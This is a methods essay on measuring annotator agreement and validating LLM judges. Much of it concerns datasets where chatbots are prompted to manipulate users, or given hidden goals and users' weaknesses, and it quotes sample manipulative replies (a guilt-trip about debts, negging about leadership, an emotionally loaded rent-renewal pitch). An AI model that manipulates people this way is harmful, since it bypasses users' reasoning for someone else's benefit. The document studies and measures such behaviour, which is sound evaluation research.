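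Real differences of view show up as stable differences between annotators. Two people who agree unusually often on one half of the questions should also do so on the other half. Researchers can also leave out one annotator at a time. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) did this with three examiners who graded Thai bar-exam essays. Leaving out one of the examiners gave an alpha of 0.76 for the other two. With all three, alpha never rose above 0.49, whichever single answer the researchers left out.

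Leaving out three disputed answers to the same exam question raised the alpha for all three examiners to 0.73, so the disagreement was mostly about that question. Asking the third examiner to explain those three grades would be more useful than removing that examiner from the panel.

For ratings, a statistical model can separate an annotator's strictness from the content. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a Rasch model, in which the log-odds of choosing one point on the scale over the point below are:

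log-odds = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful a comment is, δ is how difficult the survey item is, α is how strict the rater is, and τ is the threshold for that point on the scale. A rater with a high α gives lower scores to every comment. This strictness has little effect in a pairwise comparison because it applies to both responses.

The Rasch model can also reveal problems when agreement is high. When nine language models rated comments for violence, their alpha was 0.758, but the Rasch thresholds were out of order. This suggests that neighbouring points on the scale did not work as separate steps.

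### Reliable averages from unreliable answers

An average can be reliable even when individuals agree little. In the explainer study, annotators put the human expert's explanation last in 59% of 312 rankings, far more than the one-third expected by chance. This tendency is fairly clear even though agreement was only 0.167. It is less certain that other people would show the same tendency, because much of it could come from one of the three annotators.

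If annotators' errors are independent, the *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of k annotators, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The result is the expected correlation between the averages from two separate groups of k annotators, much like split-half reliability.

| Reliability of one annotator | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 10 annotators | 20 annotators |
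|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Errors that annotators share, such as a common liking for long responses, do not average out.

Win rates benefit from averaging too. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of picking the new model on every question. Two annotators agree only 52% of the time, but 400 questions with one judgement each give a win rate of 60%, with a margin of about 5 points. If the disagreement comes from two camps with opposite views, the average is still precise, but it depends on how many people the researchers recruited from each camp.

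Three annotators are far too few to validate an LLM judge question by question if a single annotator's reliability is 0.17. The team can collect more annotations per question, or check only whether the judge ranks whole models as people do.

Judges often look better than people because studies compare judges with the human majority but compare people with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people agreed with each other 56% of the time, while the judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. The majority is less noisy than one person, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If three equally accurate people had judged each pair, a fourth would match their majority about 59% of the time, which would reduce the judge's lead from 16 points to 13.

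Reward models can learn from noisy labels, but if annotators disagree because they hold different views, the model will mostly learn the view of the larger group.

### The alternative annotator test

A judge doesn't have to match the majority every time to be useful, since people don't either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing whether the judge is a good alternative to hiring another annotator. For comparisons, the test works like this:

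1. At least three people and the judge answer the same 50 to 100 questions.
2. The researchers leave out one person. For each question, they calculate what share of the remaining people agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person they left out.
3. They count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's. An equal result counts for both.
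4. They test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε.
5. They repeat this for each person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three annotators answer A, A and B, and the judge answers A. If the researchers leave out the third annotator, the other two agree with the judge and not with the third annotator, so the judge wins. If they leave out the first, the result is a tie because the judge and the first annotator gave the same answer.

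The allowance is there because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge can therefore pass without being as good as the people it replaces. For example, a judge with a rate of 75% would pass against an expert with 85% if there were enough questions.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. In the main results, none passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared two conversations with chatbots. The experts agreed 66% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, and GPT-4o matched their majority 68% of the time. This result doesn't prove the models were poor judges, because each item had only about two annotators on average, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare with. The models are also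 from 2024, and newer ones might do better.

When people disagree, the test is harder to pass because it is difficult to tell whether the judge or a person matches the others better. If a judge fails, the team should therefore check the human labels before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

The test also requires the same people to answer every question, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. Omar and colleagues' AltRA-Test removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human answers per question, replaces one with the judge's answer, and compares alpha before and after. The judge passes if alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha). For MultiPref, which has an alpha of 0.28, alpha can fall by up to 0.07.

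This allowance grows as people agree less, so a judge that guesses can pass if alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that followed the views of the larger of two groups usually passed, even though it did not represent the smaller one. They suggest running the test separately in each group if both groups' views matter.

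The result also depends on whom the judge would replace. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and crowd workers with human coders on texts from 14 papers. The average alpha with the coders was 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowd workers, so a judge that can't replace an expert may still be better than a crowd worker.

A judge's passing for one construct is weak evidence that it will pass for another. Omar and colleagues found that replacing one annotator with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33 on MultiPref, but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.06 on a dataset about persuasion, where none of the 11 judges passed. A team that has validated a judge for helpfulness should therefore test it again before using it to measure manipulation.

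## How consistently people recognise manipulation

Since 2024, several research groups have asked people to label manipulation in conversations. Their annotators mostly agree on whether a text is manipulative, but agree much less on which tactic it uses. Labelling is difficult partly because researchers don't agree on what manipulation is.

### Definitions that give different answers

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation as language that changes or controls how someone thinks or feels, for the manipulator's benefit. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also requires the influence to be strategic and covert, and to interfere with or bypass the person's rational deliberation.

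*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a cognitive bias. The study contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if significant harm results or is likely.

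Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to move out because of a 15 percent rent increase. The chatbot openly belongs to the letting agency, and everything in its answer is true:

> Moving would cost you about $2,000. Last year a family from your building spent six weeks in a motel, and their little boy kept asking when he could go home. If you renew today, you won't have to go through that.

| Definition | What decides the case | Is the answer manipulative? |
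|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the chatbot's side benefits | Yes, the agency wants the renewal |
| Yue and colleagues | Whether the influence is covert | Arguably not, since the tenant knows what the agency wants |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Whether it gets around the tenant's reasoning | Probably, because one vivid story makes a rare outcome seem likely |
| EU AI Act | Whether significant harm is likely | Probably not, for most tenants |

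A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with this answer. If a tenants' charity with nothing to gain gave the same answer word for word, the answer would no longer fit Wang and colleagues' definition, although the story would be just as misleading.

Several of these definitions depend on what the manipulator intends, which annotators normally can't see. Yue and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having each model write out its private reasoning before every reply and showing the judges both. People who use a chatbot usually see only the reply, so they may miss manipulation that these judges would recognise.

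Lists of tactics also leave it unclear what counts as manipulation. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) includes "persuasion" among 11 manipulative techniques used in court, and defines it as influencing people through reasoning or by appealing to their interests. A lawyer's good argument would fit that definition. Akbulut and colleagues would call the same argument rational persuasion, which they regard as more benign.

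### The datasets compared

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) also collected labels, using conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, as did *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), using conversations between chatbots and simulated users.

| Study and dataset | Material | Meaning of manipulation | Annotators | Answer format | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MentalManip | 4,000 film dialogues | Influence on someone's mind for the manipulator's benefit | 17 students with tutorials, 3 per dialogue | Yes or no, then techniques | Fleiss' kappa 0.596 for yes or no |
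| Khanna and colleagues, MultiManip | 220 reality-show dialogues | Deceptive control of thoughts and emotions for personal gain | 5 students with training and a manual, all on every dialogue | Yes or no, then techniques | Fleiss' kappa 0.429 for 12 labels |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues, LegalCon | 1,063 dialogues from courts and TV court shows | 11 techniques, including persuasion | The 4 researchers | Yes or no, main manipulator, techniques | Kappa 0.68 for yes or no, alpha 0.41 for techniques |
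| Contro and colleagues, ChatbotManip | 553 AI-written chatbot conversations | 7 tactics and a general question | 7 people who passed a screening test | 7-point scale | Alpha 0.61 for the general question |
| Yue and colleagues, CogManip | 1,680 simulated chatbot conversations | Covert influence that bypasses deliberation | 14 trained graduates, 2 per conversation | 0 to 10 for each of 15 strategies | Correlation of 0.459 with an LLM judge |

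The last column combines values for two questions, whether a text is manipulative at all and which techniques it uses. The three available values for the first question are close together, from 0.596 to 0.68, and the values for the second are lower. Khanna and colleagues' 0.429 belongs with the second question because it covers 11 techniques and a "not manipulative" label, so it isn't evidence that people find reality shows harder to judge than films.

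The 0.429 is also difficult to interpret because Fleiss' kappa assumes that each person gives an item one label, but these annotators could give several. To settle disagreements, Khanna and colleagues kept whichever label or labels the most annotators had chosen. For dialogues labelled "feigning innocence", an average of only 1.78 of the five annotators had chosen that label, compared with 3.02 for dialogues without manipulation.

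All three annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer on 2,915 of the 4,000 film dialogues. Pairs of annotators therefore agreed about 82% of the time on average, which is higher than the kappa of 0.596, usually described as "moderate", might suggest. Wang and colleagues prepared 4,876 dialogues and kept 4,000 after a quality review, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

Some annotators set a higher threshold for manipulation than others, and some found that they became oversensitive after long sessions and saw manipulation in more and more dialogues. This is another reason to randomise the order of questions and keep sessions short. Annotators who felt surer of their answers didn't agree with the others more often, although with 17 people only a strong relationship would have been visible.

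Annotators agreed most on the yes-or-no question for the court dialogues, but those annotators were the researchers who had drawn up the list of techniques. They measured agreement on 100 dialogues after annotating the dataset, when they were already well practised. People who had only the written definitions might have agreed less.

### ChatbotManip in detail

Of the five datasets, ChatbotManip has the conversations most like ordinary requests for advice that turn into a sales pitch. Contro and colleagues gave a language model a scenario, several possible outcomes and one outcome to aim for. In one scenario, an airport assistant tries to sell a family a paid fast pass through security. The model then wrote both sides of the conversation, with instructions to use one of seven manipulation tactics, to be persuasive without any particular tactic, or to be helpful.

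Seven annotators judged the results. To qualify, they had to score 100% on a test in which they matched manipulation tactics to their definitions, completed a difficult English comprehension task and annotated an example conversation. The example conversation could have screened out people who understood the definitions but disagreed with the expected answers, depending on how obvious those answers were.

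For each conversation, annotators said how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that the chatbot was being manipulative in general and that it was using each tactic. Most conversations had a single annotator, but three people judged each of the 100 conversations in the agreement check:

| Statement | What the chatbot does | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative in general | Not tied to one tactic | 0.61 | 0.80 |
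| Peer pressure | Suggests that friends will think less of the user for refusing | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Fear enhancement | Dwells on a feared result of refusing and makes it more frightening | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gaslighting | Makes users doubt their judgement and rely on the chatbot's | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reciprocity pressure | Does a small favour first so that the user feels obliged | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Emotional blackmail | Threatens to sulk, withdraw friendship or punish the user in some other way | 0.24 | 0.76 |
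| Guilt-tripping | Makes the user feel guilty for not wanting to comply | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Negging | Makes users feel bad about themselves and offers compliance as the remedy | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations in which the model was told to manipulate, 75% of those in which it was told only to be persuasive, and 10% of those in which it was told to be helpful. The models are from 2024 and also wrote the user's lines, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current chatbots manipulate real people.

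The 75% could also depend on the cutoff. Contro and colleagues averaged the annotators' answers for each conversation and counted an average of 4 or more as manipulation. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, then 4 is the neutral midpoint, so a conversation counts as manipulative even if they neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement.

### Why people agree less about tactics

People can agree that a chatbot is manipulative but disagree about which tactic it is using. In one ChatbotManip conversation, a user says their team's meetings usually go fine. The chatbot replies that, without a premium upgrade, it can feel like "you're not quite hitting your stride as a leader". The chatbot had instructions to use negging. An annotator could also call this gaslighting, because it undermines the user's own view of the meetings, or fear enhancement, because it plays on a fear of looking like a poor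 leader.

If three annotators each choose a different one of these tactics, they agree completely on the general question. But on each of the three tactics, only one of the three pairs agrees, because only two people didn't choose it. Contro and colleagues found a lot of overlap between tactics. For example, annotators also saw negging in conversations written to contain gaslighting.

The general question is also easier because the dataset contrasts helpful conversations with sales pitches. These differ in many ways, and annotators need to notice only one difference to tell them apart. To distinguish guilt-tripping from negging, annotators have to work out which bad feeling the chatbot's messages are meant to cause.

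Peer pressure is an exception, with an alpha almost as high as the general question's. Its definition mentions what friends or peers will think, which annotators can look for in the text. Gaslighting, by contrast, depends on what happens in the user's mind. Annotators recognised it in 92% of the conversations written to contain it, more than any other tactic, but they also saw it in 56% of the persuasive ones. A chatbot that argues against a user's plan will often make the user doubt their own judgement, so the line between ordinary disagreement and gaslighting isn't clear.

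Some tactics may have low alphas partly because they are rare, since lopsided answers lower alpha much more than AC1. Emotional blackmail and reciprocity pressure, for example, have low alphas but AC1 values around 0.75. Guilt-tripping scores low on both measures, so rarity is a less likely explanation for it.

The gaslighting values are odd because, for yes-or-no answers, AC1 should never be clearly lower than alpha. Alpha's estimate of chance agreement is practically never below 50%, which is the highest AC1's estimate can be. Contro and colleagues may have calculated one or both coefficients from the seven-point answers, or one of the values may be a mistake. Either way, it would be unwise to read much into small differences between tactics.

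### Scoring the strength of manipulation

Annotators can differ even more when they use a numerical scale. In CogManip, a simulated user talked for four turns with an AI model that knew the user's weaknesses and had a hidden goal. Annotators then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as false urgency and flattery, for a total of up to 150.

Yue and colleagues trained all 14 annotators with the same guidelines, but some gave totals from 0 to 120, while others used the scale quite differently. Even two people who scored the same conversations used it differently. Yue and colleagues therefore standardised each annotator's totals to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 before the analysis.

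Standardising removes differences in strictness, which is reasonable here because every pair of annotators scored a similar mix of scenarios and models. But it also hides disagreement about how much manipulation there is. An annotator who finds manipulation almost everywhere and one who finds almost none can have identical standardised scores.

After standardisation, the human scores correlated at 0.459 with those of the LLM judge, GPT-4o, which means that a straight line based on the judge's scores would explain about 21% of the variation in the human ones. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence that the two are consistent, and cite a p-value of about 10<sup>−88</sup>. A p-value that small shows only that the correlation isn't zero, which is easy to establish with 1,680 conversations.

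Whether the judge's correlation of 0.459 is good depends on how well the two people who scored each conversation agreed. If their scores had a correlation of only 0.2, the average of the two would have a reliability of 0.33 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Even a perfect judge would then reach a correlation of only about 0.58 with that average, so 0.459 would be good. If the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.6, a perfect judge would reach about 0.87, and 0.459 would be poor.

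The judge's instructions also set an unusually low bar for manipulation. They cautioned against giving scores of zero lightly, and counted even one extra sentence of empathy as possible manipulation if the model had planned it. Many people would see such a sentence as kindness or good customer service.

### Manipulative texts and manipulated people

All these labels describe what a chatbot wrote, not whether the writing influenced people. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view on a public policy, finance or health topic from 0 to 100. They then either discussed the topic with a model that argued for one side or read information cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, they rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, including with money.

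Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's *propensity*, which is how often it produces manipulative cues, from its *efficacy*, which is its effect on people's beliefs and actions. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. So if annotators label model A's responses manipulative twice as often as model B's, A isn't necessarily better at changing people's minds.

The labels are still useful because efficacy is measured by the change in a person's score, which looks the same whether a trick or a good argument changed their mind. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy. They also argue that trying to get around someone's reasoning is wrong even if it fails, and counting such attempts requires someone to recognise them in the text.

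DarkBench (2025) tests models for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tactics that keep users engaged. It can show how a model behaves, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that no benchmark can show whether a real person would have changed their mind.

### An experiment that would isolate the instructions

The comparison table can't show which instructions work best, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Contro and colleagues, for example, had the strictest screening test, and the alpha for their general question was slightly higher than the kappa for MentalManip. But a chatbot instructed to manipulate may be more blatant than a film character, and the two studies used different answer formats.

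How common manipulation is in a dataset can change the result on its own. Suppose every annotator labels each text correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, whatever the mix of texts:

| Share of texts that are manipulative | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 70% (as in MentalManip) | 82% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 |

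The researchers built all these datasets to contain plenty of manipulation. A team that labels a random sample of ordinary chatbot answers should expect a lower kappa, even if its annotators are just as good.

To find out what the instructions do, researchers would have to keep everything else the same:

1. Choose 200 chatbot responses, including some that are accurate but emotionally loaded, like the letting agency's answer.
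2. Recruit 100 people and screen them all with the same reading test, which shouldn't mention manipulation.
3. Randomly assign them to four groups of 25. The first gets no definition, the second a definition based on the manipulator's benefit, the third a definition based on covert influence, and the fourth a list of tactics with examples.
4. Ask everyone the same yes-or-no question, "Is this response manipulative?", and have five people from each group judge every response.

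Each person would judge 40 responses. The margin of error for a difference in raw agreement between two groups would be about 5 points, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between annotators. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the one Röttger and colleagues found for hate speech, but not a subtle one.

Screening has to come before random assignment. If each group had to pass a test on its own definition, the groups with harder definitions would lose more people, and the groups would no longer be comparable. Training should be a separate factor for the same reason. Half of each group could do practice questions with feedback, which would show whether a definition helps by itself or only after practice.

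Researchers should compare the labels each group chooses as well as how often its members agree. If the second and third groups give the letting agency's answer the same label, they may be ignoring the definitions and relying on their own idea of manipulation. If the two groups choose different labels but the members of each agree equally often, raters can apply both definitions consistently, and the researchers have to decide which one describes what they want to measure.

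## A study worked through: which of three answers is most manipulative

Few teams have the resources for an experiment with 100 people and four sets of instructions. More often, a paper on another topic includes a small human check with one set of instructions. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check in enough detail for others to redo the calculations.

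LLM judges often miss subtle dishonesty. The researchers' paper, which they later revised, describes a test of whether a judge does better when it also sees a more honest alternative to the response it is judging. They produced the alternative with a *steering vector*, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that pushes its answers in a chosen direction. For the test, they built a dataset of manipulative and ordinary responses, then asked people whether the manipulative ones really were more manipulative.

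### The design and its cost

The dataset for the human check had 130 user questions in 13 categories, with three responses to each question. A language model wrote the responses, and some of its prompts told it to manipulate the user. For each question, three annotators picked the most and the least manipulative response. They also judged correctness.

Each survey had 15 questions, and the researchers randomised the order of the responses separately for each annotator. An instruction sheet explained manipulation and named 13 manipulative behaviours. It gave 23 to 33 minutes as the time for a survey, and the pay was $13 an hour. The size of the whole study follows from these numbers:

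| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 130 questions × 3 annotators | 390 |
| Full surveys | 390 ÷ 15 | 26 |
| Working time | 26 × 23 to 33 minutes | 10 to 14 hours |
| Pay before fees | 10 to 14.3 hours × $13 | $130 to $186 |

This is cheap for a check on a whole dataset, and the hourly rate is slightly above the $12 that Prolific recommends. But the estimates allow only 92 to 132 seconds per question to read the user's question and three responses, pick the most and least manipulative, and judge correctness. Annotators in HREF took about 180 seconds to compare two responses. Those responses may have been longer, but anyone who kept to the lower estimate probably had to skim.

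If each person took one survey, the study had 26 annotators, who each answered 15 questions. That is a good number for a small study, and the result doesn't depend on the taste of two or three people. But 15 answers are too few to tell whether an annotator was careless or just had unusual views.

### From two clicks to a yes or no

In an invented example, a user asks whether to pay off a student loan early or save the money. The ordinary response compares the interest rates on the loan and the savings account. The response from a model prompted to manipulate says that people who care about their family don't leave debts unpaid, and urges the user to pay off the loan today. A third response suggests asking the lender about fees.

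| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Order on the annotator's screen | 1: fees; 2: family and debt; 3: interest rates |
| The annotator's choices | Most manipulative: 2; least manipulative: 1 |
| Implicit ranking by slot | 2, 3, 1 |
| Implicit ranking by response | Family and debt, interest rates, fees |
| Does the prompted response rank above the ordinary one? | Yes |

Eshuijs and colleagues then reduced each ranking to two binary comparisons. Their main result comes from the comparison in the last row of the table.

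This step makes the result easy to understand but loses some information. Three of the six possible rankings lead to a "yes", so an annotator who guesses produces a "yes" half the time. One of those three rankings puts the advice about fees as most manipulative and the guilt trip second. A "yes" also doesn't show whether either response was manipulative at all.

### A clear majority and little agreement

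Eshuijs and colleagues dropped four of the 13 categories after inspection and based their main result on the remaining nine, which had ten questions each. Annotators rated the response the model was prompted to make manipulative as more manipulative than the ordinary one for 83 of those 90 questions (92.22%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 96%, so guessing can't explain the result.

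The agreement between annotators looks much worse:

| Judgement | Alpha, all 13 categories | Alpha, nine retained categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by manipulation | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Correctness | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Alpha was close to zero for the single choices, as opposed to the rankings. Annotators in ChatbotManip reached 0.61 on their general question, but they judged one conversation at a time, and many of those conversations were open sales pitches.

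These values need intervals too. Researchers can get them by resampling, as *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) does for labels from language models. Without the raw data, only a rough calculation is possible. If annotators rank nearly independently, an alpha of 0.23 from 90 questions has a margin of error of about 0.08. So 0.20 and 0.23 are practically the same, and dropping the four categories did not noticeably improve agreement.

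Annotators may have agreed so little on correctness, even though it sounds more objective than manipulation, because the three responses were about equally correct. A prompt that tells a model to manipulate someone doesn't necessarily make it say anything false, and when annotators have little difference to judge, alpha should be close to zero. It is also possible that one response was clearly wrong and the annotators lacked the knowledge or time to notice.

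### Why both results can be true

Eshuijs and colleagues explain the low agreement by a tendency that the annotators share. Suppose every annotator has a 72% chance of ranking the prompted response above the ordinary one, whatever the question. Two annotators then agree if both do so or if neither does:

expected agreement = 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60

The observed agreement was 0.59. Putting both numbers into the formula for alpha gives:

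alpha = 1 − (1 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ −0.02

So alpha is about zero even though everyone leans the same way, again because the answers are lopsided. If the labels had been assigned at random for each question, the same answers would have had an alpha of about 0.18.

The alpha of 0.23 for the rankings fits the same explanation, because a ranking's alpha counts the shared tendency as agreement. Suppose annotators rank the prompted response above each of the other two 77% of the time and are evenly split between those two. The prompted response then has an average place of 1.46, and each of the others has an average place of 2.27. If the annotators have nothing else in common, the expected correlation between two of their rankings depends only on how far these averages are from the middle place, 2:

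expected correlation = (0.54² + 0.27² + 0.27²) / 2 ≈ 0.22

That is almost exactly the observed alpha. Annotators could generally tell which kind of response was more manipulative, but there is hardly any sign that they agreed about which *questions* had the more convincing examples.

The ordinary response came out as more manipulative on seven questions, but this is no evidence that anything was wrong with the prompted responses to those questions. If annotators pick the prompted response 77% of the time on every question, at least two of the three annotators will go against it by chance on about 12 of the 90 questions.

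### From 77% to 92%

A majority of three is more reliable than one person. Eshuijs and colleagues used a simulation to examine this, but for independent annotators the result can be worked out exactly. If each one ranks the prompted response higher with probability p, then:

P(majority) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.77, this gives 0.46 + 0.41, or about 87%.

| Chance for one annotator | Expected agreement of two | Expected majority of three |
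|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 72% | 60% | 81% |
| 77% | 65% | 87% |
| 83% | 72% | 92% |

The explanation therefore accounts for most of the 92.22%, but not all of it. At a rate of 77%, independent annotators would match or beat that result (83 of 90 questions) about 7% of the time, so luck could explain the rest. At 72%, they would almost never do so, which means the lower rate can explain the low agreement but not the main result.

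The gap would be wider if some questions were easier than others. If the chance is 90% on half of the questions and 64% on the other half, the average is still 77%, but the expected majority falls to 84%. The extra votes on the easy questions add little because a majority was already very likely there.

Counting the dissenting votes shows how the majority could be strong while agreement was weak. If 77% of the 270 judgements on the retained questions favoured the "right" side, about 62 went against it. The seven reversed questions account for at least 14 of those, which leaves up to 48 questions on which one annotator was outvoted by the other two. If there were 48, all three annotators agreed on only 35 questions and raw agreement was 59%, even though the majority went the expected way on 92% of questions.

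So the dissent is spread thinly over about half of the dataset, not concentrated in a few bad items. That is good for the overall result but a problem for anyone who wants to use the individual labels. If 0.23 is the reliability of one annotator's ranking, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three a reliability of only 0.47, and reaching 0.80 would take 14 annotators per question. At the same rate of pay, that would have cost about $600 to $870.

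### The match with the LLM judge

Eshuijs and colleagues also compared the human labels with those of an LLM judge. The two matched in 84.3% of cases, against an expected 77.4%.

The expected value is high because people and the judge both usually pick the prompted response. For instance, two sources that each pick it 87% of the time, independently of each other, match this often:

expected match = 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77.4%

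Only the remaining 6.9 points can count as evidence that people and the judge saw the same thing in particular responses. Corrected for chance as in kappa, the match is (0.843 − 0.774)/(1 − 0.774), or about 0.31. With 90 questions, the margin of error on 84.3% is about 7.5 points, so the 6.9 points could be due to chance.

A judge that always recognised the prompted response would match the human verdict on 92.22% of the retained questions, so noise in the human labels doesn't limit the match to 84.3%. The lower match suggests that the judge sometimes picked the ordinary response, usually on questions where people didn't.

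### Problems with the instructions

The instruction sheet named the same behaviours that the researchers had used to generate the responses. Suppose the researchers prompt the model to make the user feel guilty, and then tell annotators on the sheet that making people feel guilty is manipulative. If annotators pick that response, their choice shows that the model followed its prompt and that people can recognise the result, but not that they would have called it manipulative without the list.

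This may be all the researchers need to check a dataset. If the paper's definition of manipulation includes these behaviours, annotators should know what they are. But the examples on the instruction sheet make the 92.22% weaker evidence of how ordinary people understand manipulation, and the figure would probably be lower without them.

The sheet's short gloss is also a problem, because it describes the manipulative response as "more biased, dishonest, and less objective", which differs from the paper's definition. A chatbot can be biased without manipulating anyone, for example by saying only that renting is always a waste of money. The guilt trip about family and debt, however, contains no false statement about the loan. An annotator who follows the gloss might rank the remark about renting as more manipulative, while one who follows the list of behaviours would pick the guilt trip.

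Both would be following the instructions. This could explain some of the low agreement, but the researchers tried only one version of the sheet, so we can't tell how much. Giving half of the annotators a version without the gloss would not have cost more in pay, but with 45 retained questions per version, it would have detected only a large improvement.

The word "dishonest" also makes the study's two questions harder to separate, because an annotator who spots a factual error may take it as dishonesty and count it under manipulation as well as correctness.

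### The four dropped categories

Researchers can have good reasons to drop a category. The model may have ignored the prompt, or the behaviour may be hard for people to recognise in a short text. Some behaviours do seem harder than others. Khanna and colleagues' annotators found anger and shaming fairly straightforward but struggled with accusation and denial.

Choosing categories after inspecting their results can improve the overall result by itself. Suppose the true rate is 85% in all 13 categories, with ten questions in each. Some categories will do worse than others by chance. If researchers drop the four with the lowest results, the other nine will average about 90%, although the responses are no better.

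The dropped categories contain 40 of the 130 questions. If the annotators' verdicts on those were no better than a coin toss, the prompted response would have come out ahead on about 103 of the 130, or 79%. If it had lost on all 40, which is hardly plausible, it would still have been ahead on 83, or 64%. That is too far above 50% to be chance, so the dropped categories could not have reversed the result. The figure of 92.22%, however, applies only to the nine categories that the researchers kept.

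Eshuijs and colleagues report alpha both with and without the dropped categories, and agreement was low either way. Reporting the main result both ways would have been just as useful. They could also have inspected the categories in a pilot, fixed the list, and then collected new judgements on the remaining categories.

### The order of the responses

Eshuijs and colleagues randomised the order for each annotator, but they don't report testing whether position affected the choices. Because the order was random, a position effect would have made the result look weaker. If position alone decided one in ten choices between the two responses, a true tendency of 80% would be measured as 77%. A position effect could also explain some of the disagreement.

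If the survey software saved the order in which it showed the answers, the researchers could still run the test. If the answer shown first really received 40% of the "most manipulative" choices and the other two received 30% each, a study of this size would have about a 70% chance of detecting the difference.

### The researchers' defence

Eshuijs and colleagues respond to the low agreement by saying they claim only that responses prompted to manipulate are more manipulative on the whole. In their view, the annotators' job was to confirm this overall difference, not to supply a correct label for each question.

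This is a good defence, and the numbers support it. The direction holds under every assumption about the dropped categories, and a shared tendency explains the low alpha without assuming that the annotators were careless. The defence is also enough for the dataset's main purpose, which is to compare an LLM judge that sees an honest alternative with one that doesn't. If 8% of the labels are wrong, because the prompt failed and the ordinary response is the more manipulative one, a judge that is right 95% of the time would score only about 88%. But the wrong labels lower both judges' scores in much the same way, so the better judge should still score higher.

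The defence doesn't cover finer conclusions. Each category has only ten questions, so a result of nine out of ten has a confidence interval from about 60% to 98%. These annotations therefore can't show that people recognise one of the 13 behaviours more easily than another, and a judge that disagrees with the annotators about a single response may well be right.
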